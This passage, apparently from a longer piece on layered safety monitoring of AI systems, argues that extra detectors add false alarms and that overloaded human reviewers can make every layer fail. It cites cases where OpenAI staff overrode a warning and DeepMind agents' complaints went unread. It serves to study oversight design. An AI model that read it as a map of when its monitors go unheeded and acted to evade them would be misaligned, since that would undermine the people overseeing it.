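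Extra layers also produce extra false alarms. Three detectors that each flag 1% of normal runs can together flag up to 3%. In a system with 100,000 normal runs a day, that is up to 2,000 more false alarms a day than one detector would produce. If the same few people handle every alarm, their mistakes can make all the layers fail. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after an early warning, and nobody was reading when DeepMind's agents complained. Another detector would have helped in either case only if someone had acted on its alarm.
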